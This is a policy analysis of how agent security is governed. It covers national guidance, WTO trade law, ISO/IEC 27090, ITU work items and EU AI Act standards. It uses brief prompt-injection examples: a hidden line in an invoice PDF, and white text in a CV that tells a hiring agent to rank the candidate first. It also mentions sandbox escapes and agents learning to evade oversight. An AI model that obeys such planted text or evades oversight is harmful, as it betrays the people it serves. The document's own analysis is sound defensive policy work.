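Suppose a vendor sells its agent in six countries, each with its own guidance. To compare every document with every other, the vendor would need 15 comparisons (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If there were a common standard, the vendor could compare each document with that instead and would need only six. If each comparison took, say, four working days, the work would fall from 60 days to 24. A seventh country would add six comparisons without the standard and one with it.

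This arithmetic overstates the standard's advantage, because a sensible vendor would not make all 15 comparisons. It would write its own list of controls and compare each of the six documents with that list, which also takes six comparisons. The standard's larger benefit is that vendors can share the work. If 100 vendors each keep a private list, they make 600 comparisons in total, and a customer has no particular reason to trust any one of those comparisons. With a common standard, somebody could publish six comparisons for all the vendors to use.

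The May guidance has already removed some of the duplication, since six agencies agreed on almost a single text. A vendor that sells only in their countries can start from one document, but a vendor that also sells in Singapore or Japan would need to consult others. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also published considerations for autonomous agents. Nannini and colleagues describe them as aligned with but not identical to the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, so a vendor would still have to find the differences.

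Small companies probably suffer most from such differences, because they have as many documents to read and compare as large ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) raised this concern about AI regulation generally in its 2024 report *Trading with Intelligence*. According to eTrade for all's *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade*, the WTO thought fragmented rules might particularly affect the trade opportunities of micro, small and medium-sized businesses.

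### Weight in trade law

Trade law gives international standards a status that national guidance lacks. Under Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a WTO member that introduces a technical regulation must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis" for it. The duty applies where such standards exist or are almost complete. It limits how far a member's regulations can depart from those standards, though it does not require any member to regulate.

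In the leading case, the EU allowed only one species, found in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines, and Peru complained because its own fish was a different species. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, covered the same kind of product. As Maidana-Eletti explains in *International Food Standards and WTO Law*, the WTO's judges ruled against the EU, holding that a regulation must have a "very strong and very close relationship" with a standard to count as based on it and, at the very least, must not contradict it.

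The same reasoning could apply to agents. If the 15-minute credential limit became an international standard and one country then passed a law setting a five-minute limit, a foreign vendor whose product met the standard would have to redesign it or leave that market. The vendor could not complain to the WTO, since only governments can, but its government could argue there that the law contradicted the standard.

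Article 2.4 has an exception for standards that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, for example for fundamental climatic, geographical or technological reasons. The country with the five-minute limit might argue that attackers now empty accounts within ten minutes, so the standard no longer protects anyone. That would be a serious argument in a field that changes as quickly as AI. The complaining country may also have the harder task. According to Maidana-Eletti, the panel in a later dispute over tuna required Mexico, the complainant, to show that the standard it relied on was both effective and appropriate.

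Developing countries have more freedom, because under Article 12.4 they should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it accords with an international standard and serves one of the aims the treaty lists. Another country can rebut the presumption with evidence. The listed aims include national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety and the environment. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so a government would need to present a rule about payment agents as, say, a way to prevent fraud. This presumption protects a government in disputes with other governments, unlike the EU's presumption of conformity, which helps a company show that its product meets the law.

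Companies with certificates also benefit, because Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of foreign testing and certification whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures offer assurance equivalent to their own. Guidance without a certification scheme produces no results for another country to accept.

### Why national guidance does not count

A document from one government, or from a few allies, cannot be an international standard under the treaty, because an international body must be open to at least all WTO members. The WTO Appellate Body applied this test in 2012, when Mexico challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from a dolphin conservation agreement that other countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. The judges decided that the body was not open.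 Drawing partly on principles adopted by a WTO committee, they said a body must be open without discrimination "at every stage of standards development".

The six agencies that wrote the May guidance would clearly fail this test. An agency in Brazil or Kenya had no right to join the drafting, and inviting it to endorse the text afterwards would not fix that. If Australia made the guidance compulsory, that would not give it a presumption under Article 2.5, and no other country would have to base its own law on the text.

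Wide membership may not be enough to make guidance an international standard either. Australia defended its law on plain cigarette packets by citing guidelines agreed under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which had 181 parties. According to Third World Network, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel accepted in 2018 that the guidelines gave "important guidance" but found that Australia had not shown them to be a standard for plain packaging. *The FCTC and its Role in WTO Law* (Gruszczynski and Melillo, 2018) lists the panel's four conditions for a standard, which match parts of the WTO treaty's definition.

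Australia still won the case on other grounds. The presumption in Article 2.5 therefore makes a regulation easier to defend, but a government can defend a sensible regulation without it.

Because the treaty's definition includes "guidelines", an international standard made up entirely of recommendations might still count under Article 2.4, but it would probably do little to make national laws more alike. If it recommended short-lived credentials without specifying a lifetime, one country could set a limit of five minutes and another eight hours, and both could plausibly claim to have used it as a basis.

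The treaty on product rules has other limits that matter for agents. Agents sold as online services may fall outside it, and Soprana concludes that AI policies affecting trade in services come under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. WTO members have not agreed how existing rules apply to digital products, although da Fonseca Azevedo reports that some already notify AI regulations to the committee that oversees the treaty on product rules. That treaty also excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which fall under a separate procurement treaty. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after which a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing it. An international standard for agents would carry legal weight, but the WTO may not enforce it quickly.

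### What guidance does better

Guidance can keep up with attackers more easily than a standard can. Nannini and colleagues note that two important accounts of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting of the European cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents of January 2026 did not reflect them. One was a list of the top ten risks for agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. By May the six agencies had included that list among their recommended resources. Adding a link is much easier than agreeing on a requirement, but it meant that a security team reading the guidance in May could find the list.

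The May guidance is free to read, and the Australian Signals Directorate published it under a licence that lets anyone copy, translate and adapt it, even commercially, as long as they give credit. A company can therefore paste the practices into its own security manual. ISO sells most of its standards, though ETSI, ITU and the IETF publish most of theirs free. The drafts of the European cybersecurity standard were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote about them.

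Agencies can also revise guidance without reopening negotiations among dozens of national delegations. Article 2.4 does not require a government to base voluntary advice on an international standard, so the government can recommend something stricter as soon as it sees the need.

Several of the agencies also have access to secret information, which a standards committee does not. The Australian Signals Directorate and the NSA collect foreign intelligence, and they may learn of an attack that the victim never made public. Readers cannot tell how much this access shaped the May guidance, because its examples are hypothetical and the agencies do not say which practices respond to real attacks. The agencies admit that threat intelligence on AI agents is still developing and ask AI developers and other organisations to help compile it.

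Guidance can also include advice not to buy an agent, as when the six agencies suggest dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. A product standard sets the requirements an agent must meet, so it is of little use to a company that would be better off without an agent.

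## Which international standards cover agent security, and how long do they take?

ISO and IEC have published standards that help organisations secure AI systems in general. ITU's security group is writing texts on agents but had approved none of them by the end of its June 2026 meeting.

| Text | Status | Does it contain requirements? | What it covers on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, security threats to AI systems | Published October 2026 | No, it offers guidance | Prompt injection, but no clause devoted to agents |
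| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published 2023 | Yes, for organisations | Nothing specific |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Approved project in 2024 | No, planned as guidance | Oversight of AI systems in general |
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI terms | Published 2022; an amendment is meant to define agents | No, it defines terms | A broad, older definition |
| ITU X.sr-AI, security of AI systems | "Determined" in June 2026 | Its title promises them | AI systems in general |
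| 24 other ITU items on agents | In development in June 2026 | Some should | Identity, use of tools, data, testing and more |

### ISO/IEC 27090 on attacks against AI

ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest ISO/IEC text to a standard on agent security. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. The page *ISO/IEC 27090* on ISO27001security, a specialist website about ISO's security standards, also gives October.

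The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including prompt injection and poisoning (planting false information in the material a model learns from). It has about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what harm it can do, and how to detect and limit it. The people in charge of the invoice agent would therefore find advice on the hidden line in the PDF. But a page per attack leaves little room to discuss what can happen when the misled model also holds a bank credential.

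A certifier could do little with ISO/IEC 27090, because ISO's summary describes it as guidance. The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) was titled "Guidance for addressing security threats", and the final draft in March 2026 kept the word "guidance". By June, ISO/IEC had dropped the word from the English title, although the German title still includes *Leitfaden* (guide). A buyer who sees only the new English title could easily expect requirements.

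ISO/IEC 27090's number may also mislead buyers into thinking that companies can be certified to it. ANSI distinguishes two older standards in the same family: organisations can obtain certification to ISO/IEC 27001, while ISO/IEC 27002 gives detailed guidance on security controls. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, like 27002. A company could adopt its measures within a security programme certified to 27001, but the certificate would still be for 27001.

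ISO27001security also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. That omission matters more for agents than for most software. A company that followed ISO/IEC 27090 in full might still have little protection against the control incidents in the American practices of October 2026, which involve no attacker. The standard is also written for the owner of the AI system, so it would do little to protect people harmed by someone else's agent.

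### Management, oversight and the word "agent"

ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but they apply to how an organisation manages AI. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page on an anonymous website, counts 38 controls in the standard's annex and finds no guidance on agents, their identities or the tools they connect to. An anonymous page is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with Koch and Wellbrock's findings.

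ISO/IEC 42105 will cover human oversight. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee responsible for AI standards, listed it as an approved project in a 2024 timetable. Approval at that stage only lets the experts start drafting. Human oversight is relevant to agents because the six agencies want a person to approve any action that is costly or hard to reverse. But 42105 will be guidance, so it could explain how to organise such approvals without specifying which payments need one.

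Security requirements for agents also need a definition of "agent". ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI vocabulary, has included one since 2022. It covers almost any automated system that senses its surroundings and acts towards goals, including robot vacuum cleaners as well as the invoice agent. An amendment is meant to define agents in the current sense.

How standards define an agent will affect who can claim conformity. Under ITU's working definition, agents typically rely on large language models or similar models. If ISO and IEC adopt a wider or narrower definition, the same product could count as an agent under one set of standards but not the other.

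### New proposals in the summer of 2026

ISO circulates a monthly list of new work at all three organisations. The July list from ISO (2026) has more than a hundred ISO entries, and none of their titles mentions AI agents. No ISO title in the June list from ISO does either.

The most useful of the July proposals for agents may be ISO/IEC 26741, a framework for describing AI systems as objects of conformity assessment. The vote on whether to start work on it closed on 16 July. A certificate has to specify what the tester examined, which is difficult for agents. If the owner of the invoice agent connects a new scheduling tool the day after the test, it is debatable whether the certificate still describes the same system.

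IEC members had until 23 October to vote on a proposed technical specification of use cases for "agents in industrial automation". Engineers used that term for factory software long before language models, so the document may cover much more than the agents discussed here. In July, another ITU study group agreed a technical report on communication networks for AI agents in 5G and later mobile systems.

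These lists show only what was new in two months, so a project that began earlier, such as ISO/IEC 42119-8 on testing generative AI, would not appear. A committee can also add material on agents to a standard with a more general title. More proposals may follow, because ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) began surveying its committees and national members about opportunities for future standards at its May meeting in São Paulo.

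### ITU's 25 work items

ITU-T Study Group 17, which brings together governments, companies and universities, writes ITU's security standards. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the IETF, lists 25 work items on agents. Eight were under way before the group's plenary meeting in Geneva from 1 to 10 June, where it added the other 17. Fifteen belong to an AI security team that the group created in April, and six to its identity team.

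Several of the items bear directly on the invoice agent:

- **X.S-AIAI** deals with the moment when an agent calls another agent or an outside tool. Its authors plan to identify the threats at each step and set out a standard workflow for such calls.
- **X.AIA-dii-req** concerns agents from different makers that have to recognise each other's credentials. It is to cover the withdrawal of credentials and the safe delegation of authority.
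- **XSTR.aam** would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to the purpose its operator has declared. A bank could then notice that an agent registered to pay suppliers was applying for a loan.
- **XSTR.sem-AIA** is about methods for evaluating an agent's security.
- **XSTR.stv-OC** examines a single product, the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, for weaknesses such as prompt injection and leaks between sessions.

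The programme is broad, but some of its items seem to overlap. One covers "security requirements and guidelines" for AI agents, and another covers a security framework and technical requirements for *autonomous* AI agents. Any product that falls under the second would probably also fall under the first, so if the group finishes both, vendors will need to know which takes priority.

Much of the programme will also not produce standards. The letter lists ten items whose names begin with "XSTR", which marks them as technical reports. ITU-T Study Group 17's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the same meeting treats two of the ten as future standards, which would leave eight reports. The letter describes two of the reports, including XSTR.aam, as providing "normative" mechanisms, meaning rules that users must follow to conform. But the summary classes technical reports as non-normative, so the drafters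 will have to make the mechanisms non-normative or change the type of document.

Getting a proposal onto the programme is fairly easy. Across all security topics, the group accepted 71 of the 78 new items members proposed in June (91%). The 17 new items on agents therefore show plenty of interest among the members who proposed them, but they are weaker evidence that governments will support the finished texts. Members in South Korea and China submitted about two thirds of the meeting's 221 written contributions, and American members submitted one.

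### What "determination" means

The agent-related text closest to approval is X.sr-AI, "Security requirements for AI systems". It covers AI systems of every kind, but the group counts it among the 25 because it is meant as a foundation for the others. The group "determined" it in June.

Determination is the step in ITU's Traditional Approval Process at which the study group decides that a draft is mature enough for formal approval to begin. ITU then consults its member governments, and the group can approve the text at a later meeting if none of the governments present opposes it. (ITU has a quicker route for less sensitive texts.) X.sr-AI already has a permanent number, X.2211, but it remains a draft until the group approves it. A vendor that claimed to conform to it before then would be relying on text that could still change.

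Nor is approval a formality. In June the group approved ten texts under this process but did not approve an eleventh, on digital watermarking.

The group's next full plenary runs from 20 to 29 January 2027, more than seven months after the determination. It scheduled two short online plenaries before then, but neither was for approving standards. The October one was to announce the January events, and the December one was to finalise letters to ITU's advisory group.

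Smaller working parties can also determine texts between plenaries, as one did in April 2026 with security guidelines for generative AI services. If a working party determined one of the older agent items at its September meeting in Chongqing, China, that item could also come up for approval in January. The 17 items added in June are unlikely to be ready so soon. The group has recently held a full plenary every six to eight months, so an item determined in January would probably have to wait until the second half of 2027 for approval.

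### The focus group on trust and identity

ITU (2026) launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July, at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Anyone with relevant expertise can join, including people whose employers are not ITU members. The organisers planned a first meeting in Paris in November and a second in Geneva on 19 January 2027, the day before the study group's plenary opens.

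The group starts from the observation that knowing an agent's identity is not enough to decide whether it deserves trust. A bank may know exactly which company's agent is requesting a payment and still have good reason to refuse, such as the agent beginning to behave strangely. The group's terms of reference therefore treat trust as something that people establish, keep checking and sometimes withdraw. One suggested study would look at what evidence each of those steps needs. Another would examine the record of who gave an agent its authority and for what. A third would assess whether X.509, the ITU standard behind the digital certificates that websites use, can be adapted for agents.

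The group also plans security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, and a roadmap to coordinate the work of different standards bodies. To become a standard, any of these outputs would still have to go through Study Group 17's usual process.

ITU excluded AI governance and agent protocols from the group's scope. Agent protocols are the message formats that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other. The group can therefore describe what a bank should be able to learn about an agent before accepting a payment request, but other bodies will have to specify the messages that carry this information. The group also will not decide who inside a company should be responsible for the agent. These limits may help the group finish, since other bodies are already working on protocols, but developers will have little use for its results unless they fit the protocols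 that others choose.

### How an ISO project moves

An ISO project goes through six main stages, each numbered in public catalogues. The dates for ISO/IEC 27090 show how its time was divided among these stages.

| Stage | What happens | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start | Work began in 2022 |
| 20, preparation | Experts write a working draft | 2022 to early 2025, together with stage 30 |
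| 30, committee | The committee comments on the draft and seeks consensus | See above |
| 40, enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on a draft International Standard | Draft issued April 2025; ballot closed by 10 July 2025 |
| 50, approval | National bodies hold a confirming vote on a final draft | Final draft registered 12 March 2026 |
| 60, publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | 14 October 2026 |

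According to ISO, both the enquiry draft and the final draft need support from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. Each project has a target of 18, 24 or 36 months, and most of the proposals in the July 2026 list have a 36-month target.

ISO/IEC 27090 took longer than that, between three years nine months and four years nine months, depending on when in 2022 it began. The official start may have come after the first discussions. Writing the text up to the enquiry draft took most of that time, but the later stages were also slow. The standard came out fifteen months after national bodies voted on the complete draft, in a ballot that ISO/IEC recorded in July 2025. ISO/IEC took eight of those months to register the final draft and another seven to publish it.

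The companion standard on privacy in AI systems also took about three years to reach a vote on its enquiry draft. Its developers began work in 2023, and national bodies were due to vote by the end of February 2026, according to ISO27001security.

### What happened to agents in the meantime

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. At that point, the main security worry about a language model was what it might say. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, came out in November 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser. The standard's enquiry draft was published three months later, and the ballot on it closed in July. A week after that, OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT.

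The standard published in October could hardly have taken account of OpenClaw, the six agencies' guidance or the summer's disclosures of escapes from test environments. National bodies can approve or reject a final draft, but they cannot add a chapter to it. The final draft was ready at about the time OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and the guidance and disclosures came later.

ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post written before the standard was published, criticizes the "sausage machine" that produces such standards. It also notes that this one omits the use of AI for defence, which was attracting much interest at the time because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. But the post acknowledges that the drafters had a hard task, because AI risks and controls change almost daily and an ISO standard takes about three years or more to prepare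 and agree. It adds that the best standards improve over later editions until whole markets depend on them.

Parts of ISO/IEC 27090 remain useful despite the delay. Prompt injection worked in much the same way in 2026 as in 2022, and organisations that train their own models still have to worry about poisoned data. Advice on types of attack lasts longer than advice on particular products. This favours general wording, even though such wording makes standards hard to test. It is also a reason for caution about ITU's report on OpenClaw, which could be out of date before the group agrees on it.

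A project on agent security that started now would face the same timetable. If a national body proposed one to ISO on 4 January 2027, a twelve-week vote, typical of the proposals in the July list, would end on 29 March. The standard would then appear around the end of September 2028 with an 18-month target, or around the end of March 2030 with a 36-month target. If it took as long as the shortest estimate for ISO/IEC 27090, it would not appear until October 2030.

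## What happens when a law relies on a standard that is not ready?

A legislature that wants secure agents before 2030 has to pass its law before the standards are ready and hope that they arrive in time. The EU did this with the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By that date, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to explain those duties, and it was not about security. The EU postponed the duties through a change that took effect six days before they were due to apply.

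### Which agents the duties cover

These duties would probably not apply to the invoice agent. Nannini and colleagues class an accounting agent as high-risk only if it does something like judge people's creditworthiness. They also class agents that screen job applicants as high-risk.

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks the candidates and sends out rejections. As the agent's "provider", the company must manage the agent's risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect it against attacks. For example, a candidate might hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. Article 15 of the Act requires the agent to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its outputs, and its security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A tester can't measure "appropriate", so the Act depends on standards to make the duty more exact.

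### From request to presumption

The process starts with a request from the Commission, in this case M/613, which revises a 2023 request. CEN and CENELEC's committee JTC 21, which dates from June 2021 according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, drafts the standards. As at ISO, national standards bodies then comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.

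A published standard has effect under the Act only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission explained in a reply to the EU's Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to cite it. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements it covers, as the Commission notes in the request.

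One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The recruitment company can use EN 18286 to show that it has proper procedures for designing and checking its agent, but the standard gives it no presumption that the agent withstands the hidden line in the CV.

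### What the security draft would require

The draft European standard prEN 18282 is meant to do that. Under the version that went to public enquiry in May, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the recruitment company, as a provider, would describe where and how its agent works, list what an attacker might target, and identify the agent's weaknesses and the likely threats. It would then decide which risks matter, choose measures against them, test those measures against acceptance criteria and document everything. For most kinds of attack, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent the attack, detect it, respond to it, repair the damage and limit the consequences.

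The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, and the line in the CV would count as indirect. But it spends only about a page on threats to generative models, including large language models, and more than two on poisoned training data. No heading mentions agents, tools or privileges.

The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This makes sense for an image classifier, whose distinctive weaknesses are in the model, but many of the best defences for an agent are conventional, such as expiring credentials and a service that checks every request. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing Article 15 for agents must cover privileges and require providers to enforce them outside the language model. A provider could follow prEN 18282 closely and still have to look elsewhere for the controls that would limit damage the most.

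The draft also deals only with attacks by third parties, so it would not cover an agent that exceeded its limits without an attacker's help. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can substitute another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable while methods are immature, but it means that two conforming agents could have quite different defences.

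### Risk management and oversight

CEN-CENELEC's companion draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), also went to enquiry in May. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they identify its risks. The recruitment company would therefore have to distinguish between an agent that sends rejections itself and one that drafts them for a manager.

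In the January drafts that Nannini and colleagues described, prEN 18229-1 covered human oversight, logging and transparency. They expect a standard on oversight to address long periods when an agent acts without anyone approving its steps. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. They mostly deduced these points from the Act, because the drafts were confidential at the time.

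The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), specifies in detail which events a system should log, including events that help a customer monitor it. Agents need this detail. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the Act requires logs but names no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents. The Act's six-month minimum retention period may also end before anyone notices a slow-building attack.

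Some agents may be unable to comply even once the standards are finished. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### How late the standards are

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a catalogue entry for the security draft, shows that the draft was due to be submitted to enquiry on 27 August 2025 but was submitted on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed the draft for sale from €149.80. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, five months after the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

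That date already depends on a faster procedure. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a delayed draft could skip the final vote if the enquiry result was positive. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes this route and a national body comments that it covers agents' tools in too little detail, the first edition will probably be published without the missing detail.

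European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has also asked the Commission to make the way standards bodies develop EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026, published on 27 November).

After publication, the Commission still has to cite the standard. For EN 18286, citation came 94 days after adoption. With the same interval, a security standard published on 12 January 2027 would be cited in mid-April, leaving providers about seven and a half months before the new deadline. Any further delay, or an objection from the Commission, would shorten that period.

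### What the EU did to the dates

The Commission proposed a remedy on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the "digital omnibus" on AI. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission confirmed that supporting documents were available, with a delay of six months for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and twelve months for AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The supporting documents could have been harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. Final deadlines would have applied if no confirmation came.

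So the Commission was willing to accept guidance in place of a standard, at least for deciding when duties would begin. If it had confirmed suitable guidelines on 1 September 2026, the recruitment company's duties would have begun on 1 March 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, instead made the proposal's final deadlines the fixed start dates. A company can plan for a fixed date more easily than for one that depends on an announcement. As of December 2026, these are the main dates:

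| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates do not depend on standards. If prEN 18282 is still a draft in December 2027, the recruitment company will have to comply with Article 15 anyway, unless legislators amend the Act again.

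The effects of the postponement will also last longer than sixteen months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the company sells its first recruitment agent on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling agents of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the underlying language model would probably end the exemption, but it is less clear whether adding a single tool would.

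Some related duties kept their old dates. Pustozerova and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. The practical effect of this duty is unclear, because the postponement also covers the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

### The fallback nobody has used

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if standards bodies miss the deadline for a standard it requested. It may do this only if it expects no suitable standard to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it repeals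 the specifications.

This is the closest that EU law comes to letting a government document replace a standard. The Commission would have to adopt the specifications as an implementing act, a form of secondary law, so they would no longer be guidance in the ordinary sense. The presumption would come from that act, so an advisory document on the same subject would not create one, however well written.

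In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council listed common specifications among the instruments that were late. The Commission may have hesitated to issue them because the standards still seemed to be coming, which weakens the legal case for issuing common specifications instead. It would also have needed people who could write testable security requirements for AI, and many of the obvious candidates were probably busy working on the standards.

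### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission has issued draft guidelines that, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), explain which systems count as high-risk, including complex or interconnected ones. The guidelines should help the recruitment company confirm that the duties apply to it, but it will need another source to learn how to stop a hidden instruction in a CV. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and that its help desk called its thinking on them "only preliminary".

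More guidance is coming, but slowly. The omnibus gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with existing product laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale. The monitoring guidance will include a voluntary template in place of the binding one the Act originally called for. Legislators made the change to give providers more flexibility, and evidently thought guidance was enough for paperwork that varies from company to company.

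The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that develop such models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, which began to apply the following month. Article 53 of the Act allows these companies to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code's commitment on serious incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

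However, the code covers AI models rather than the agents built on them. If the recruitment company builds its agent on another firm's model, that firm can use the code, but the recruitment company, as provider of the finished system, cannot. The code also gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the omnibus.

For some products, having only guidance would change who must assess them. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover *all* the Act's requirements for the AI. Otherwise an outside body must assess the product, even if the manufacturer has followed official guidance.

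The omnibus also brought agents into the Act by name. A new Annex XIV lists the kinds of AI that an outside testing body can seek authorisation to assess. It includes "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies but does not specify what the body should test.

### Three security texts with different legal force

A provider that wants to start work now can choose among several texts. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on attacks against AI systems. ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, sets security requirements for AI models and systems and was developed from British government guidance. Both address many of the same topics as prEN 18282 but have different consequences under the Act.

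| Text | Contains requirements? | Status in December 2026 | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | Published | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Published | None |
| prEN 18282 | Yes | Draft when it went to enquiry in May | Yes, once the Commission cites it |

The drafters have aligned some of the vocabulary. For example, prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes. But as of April 2026 no one had published a mapping between the three texts, and the annex on related standards in prEN 18282 is one page long, too short for a clause-by-clause comparison.

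The recruitment company could follow ISO/IEC 27090 today and test its agent with a few hundred doctored CVs. It could probably reuse those results later, but it would have to work out which clauses of the European standard they satisfy and what is missing. Every other provider would have to do the same. The committees could save them much of this work by publishing a table that maps ISO/IEC 27090 to the clauses of the European standard.

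The omnibus also draws attention to another route, through the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that meets that act's security requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the act covers them. This could help companies whose agents are software products, though they must still show that they have dealt with AI-specific attacks such as prompt injection.

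### Why a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Many companies hold, or are considering, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate does not satisfy the Act, and it carries no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the Act in substance. It covers whether an organisation manages AI responsibly in light of objectives that the organisation largely sets for itself, whereas the Act requires that a particular system adequately protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Even for quality management, CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, to meet the Act's requirements.

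The security draft lists an AI management system in an annex of *recommended* organisational controls, and having one does not replace the draft's requirements on measures and testing. Certification of the management system is still useful because a certified company will already have people, records and procedures that the Act calls for, but the company will need additional evidence about the agent itself.

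### Did guidance bridge the gap?

The code of practice is the best evidence that guidance can stand in for a delayed standard. Duties for general-purpose models began on schedule without a harmonised standard, and developers had the code as an official document to follow. The Act's high-risk duties can also apply without a standard. A provider can always show compliance in its own way, and it may have to after December 2027 if no standard is ready.

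By contrast, the EU postponed the high-risk duties even though it had a date in law, a large body of published security advice and a code for the underlying models. The legislators gave the late standards as one of the main reasons. They worried about the cost to companies and about authorities in different countries interpreting the same duty differently.

The delay does not show whether good guidance would have been enough to keep the original date, because the Commission's guidance on high-risk systems was also unfinished. The legislators also blamed the late arrival of "alternative guidance" and of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. Even if prEN 18282 had been finished on time, some countries would have had nobody ready to enforce the Act.

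The difference between the two cases probably lies in who has to comply. The few companies that develop leading general-purpose models have large legal and technical teams and can discuss an ambiguous passage directly with the AI Office, so a vague sentence in a code may lead only to a few meetings in Brussels. High-risk systems come from far more companies, including small ones, and those companies answer to authorities in 27 countries. The same sentence in guidance for recruitment agents could leave hundreds of companies to interpret it on their own.

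That makes me fairly doubtful that advice like the six agencies' could have kept the high-risk duties on schedule by itself.

Common specifications might have substituted for the missing standard, because they would have given every provider and authority the same text with the same legal effect. If the security standard is delayed past December 2027, the Commission will have a stronger case for using them, and the alternative would be a second postponement.

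## How does government guidance become an international standard?

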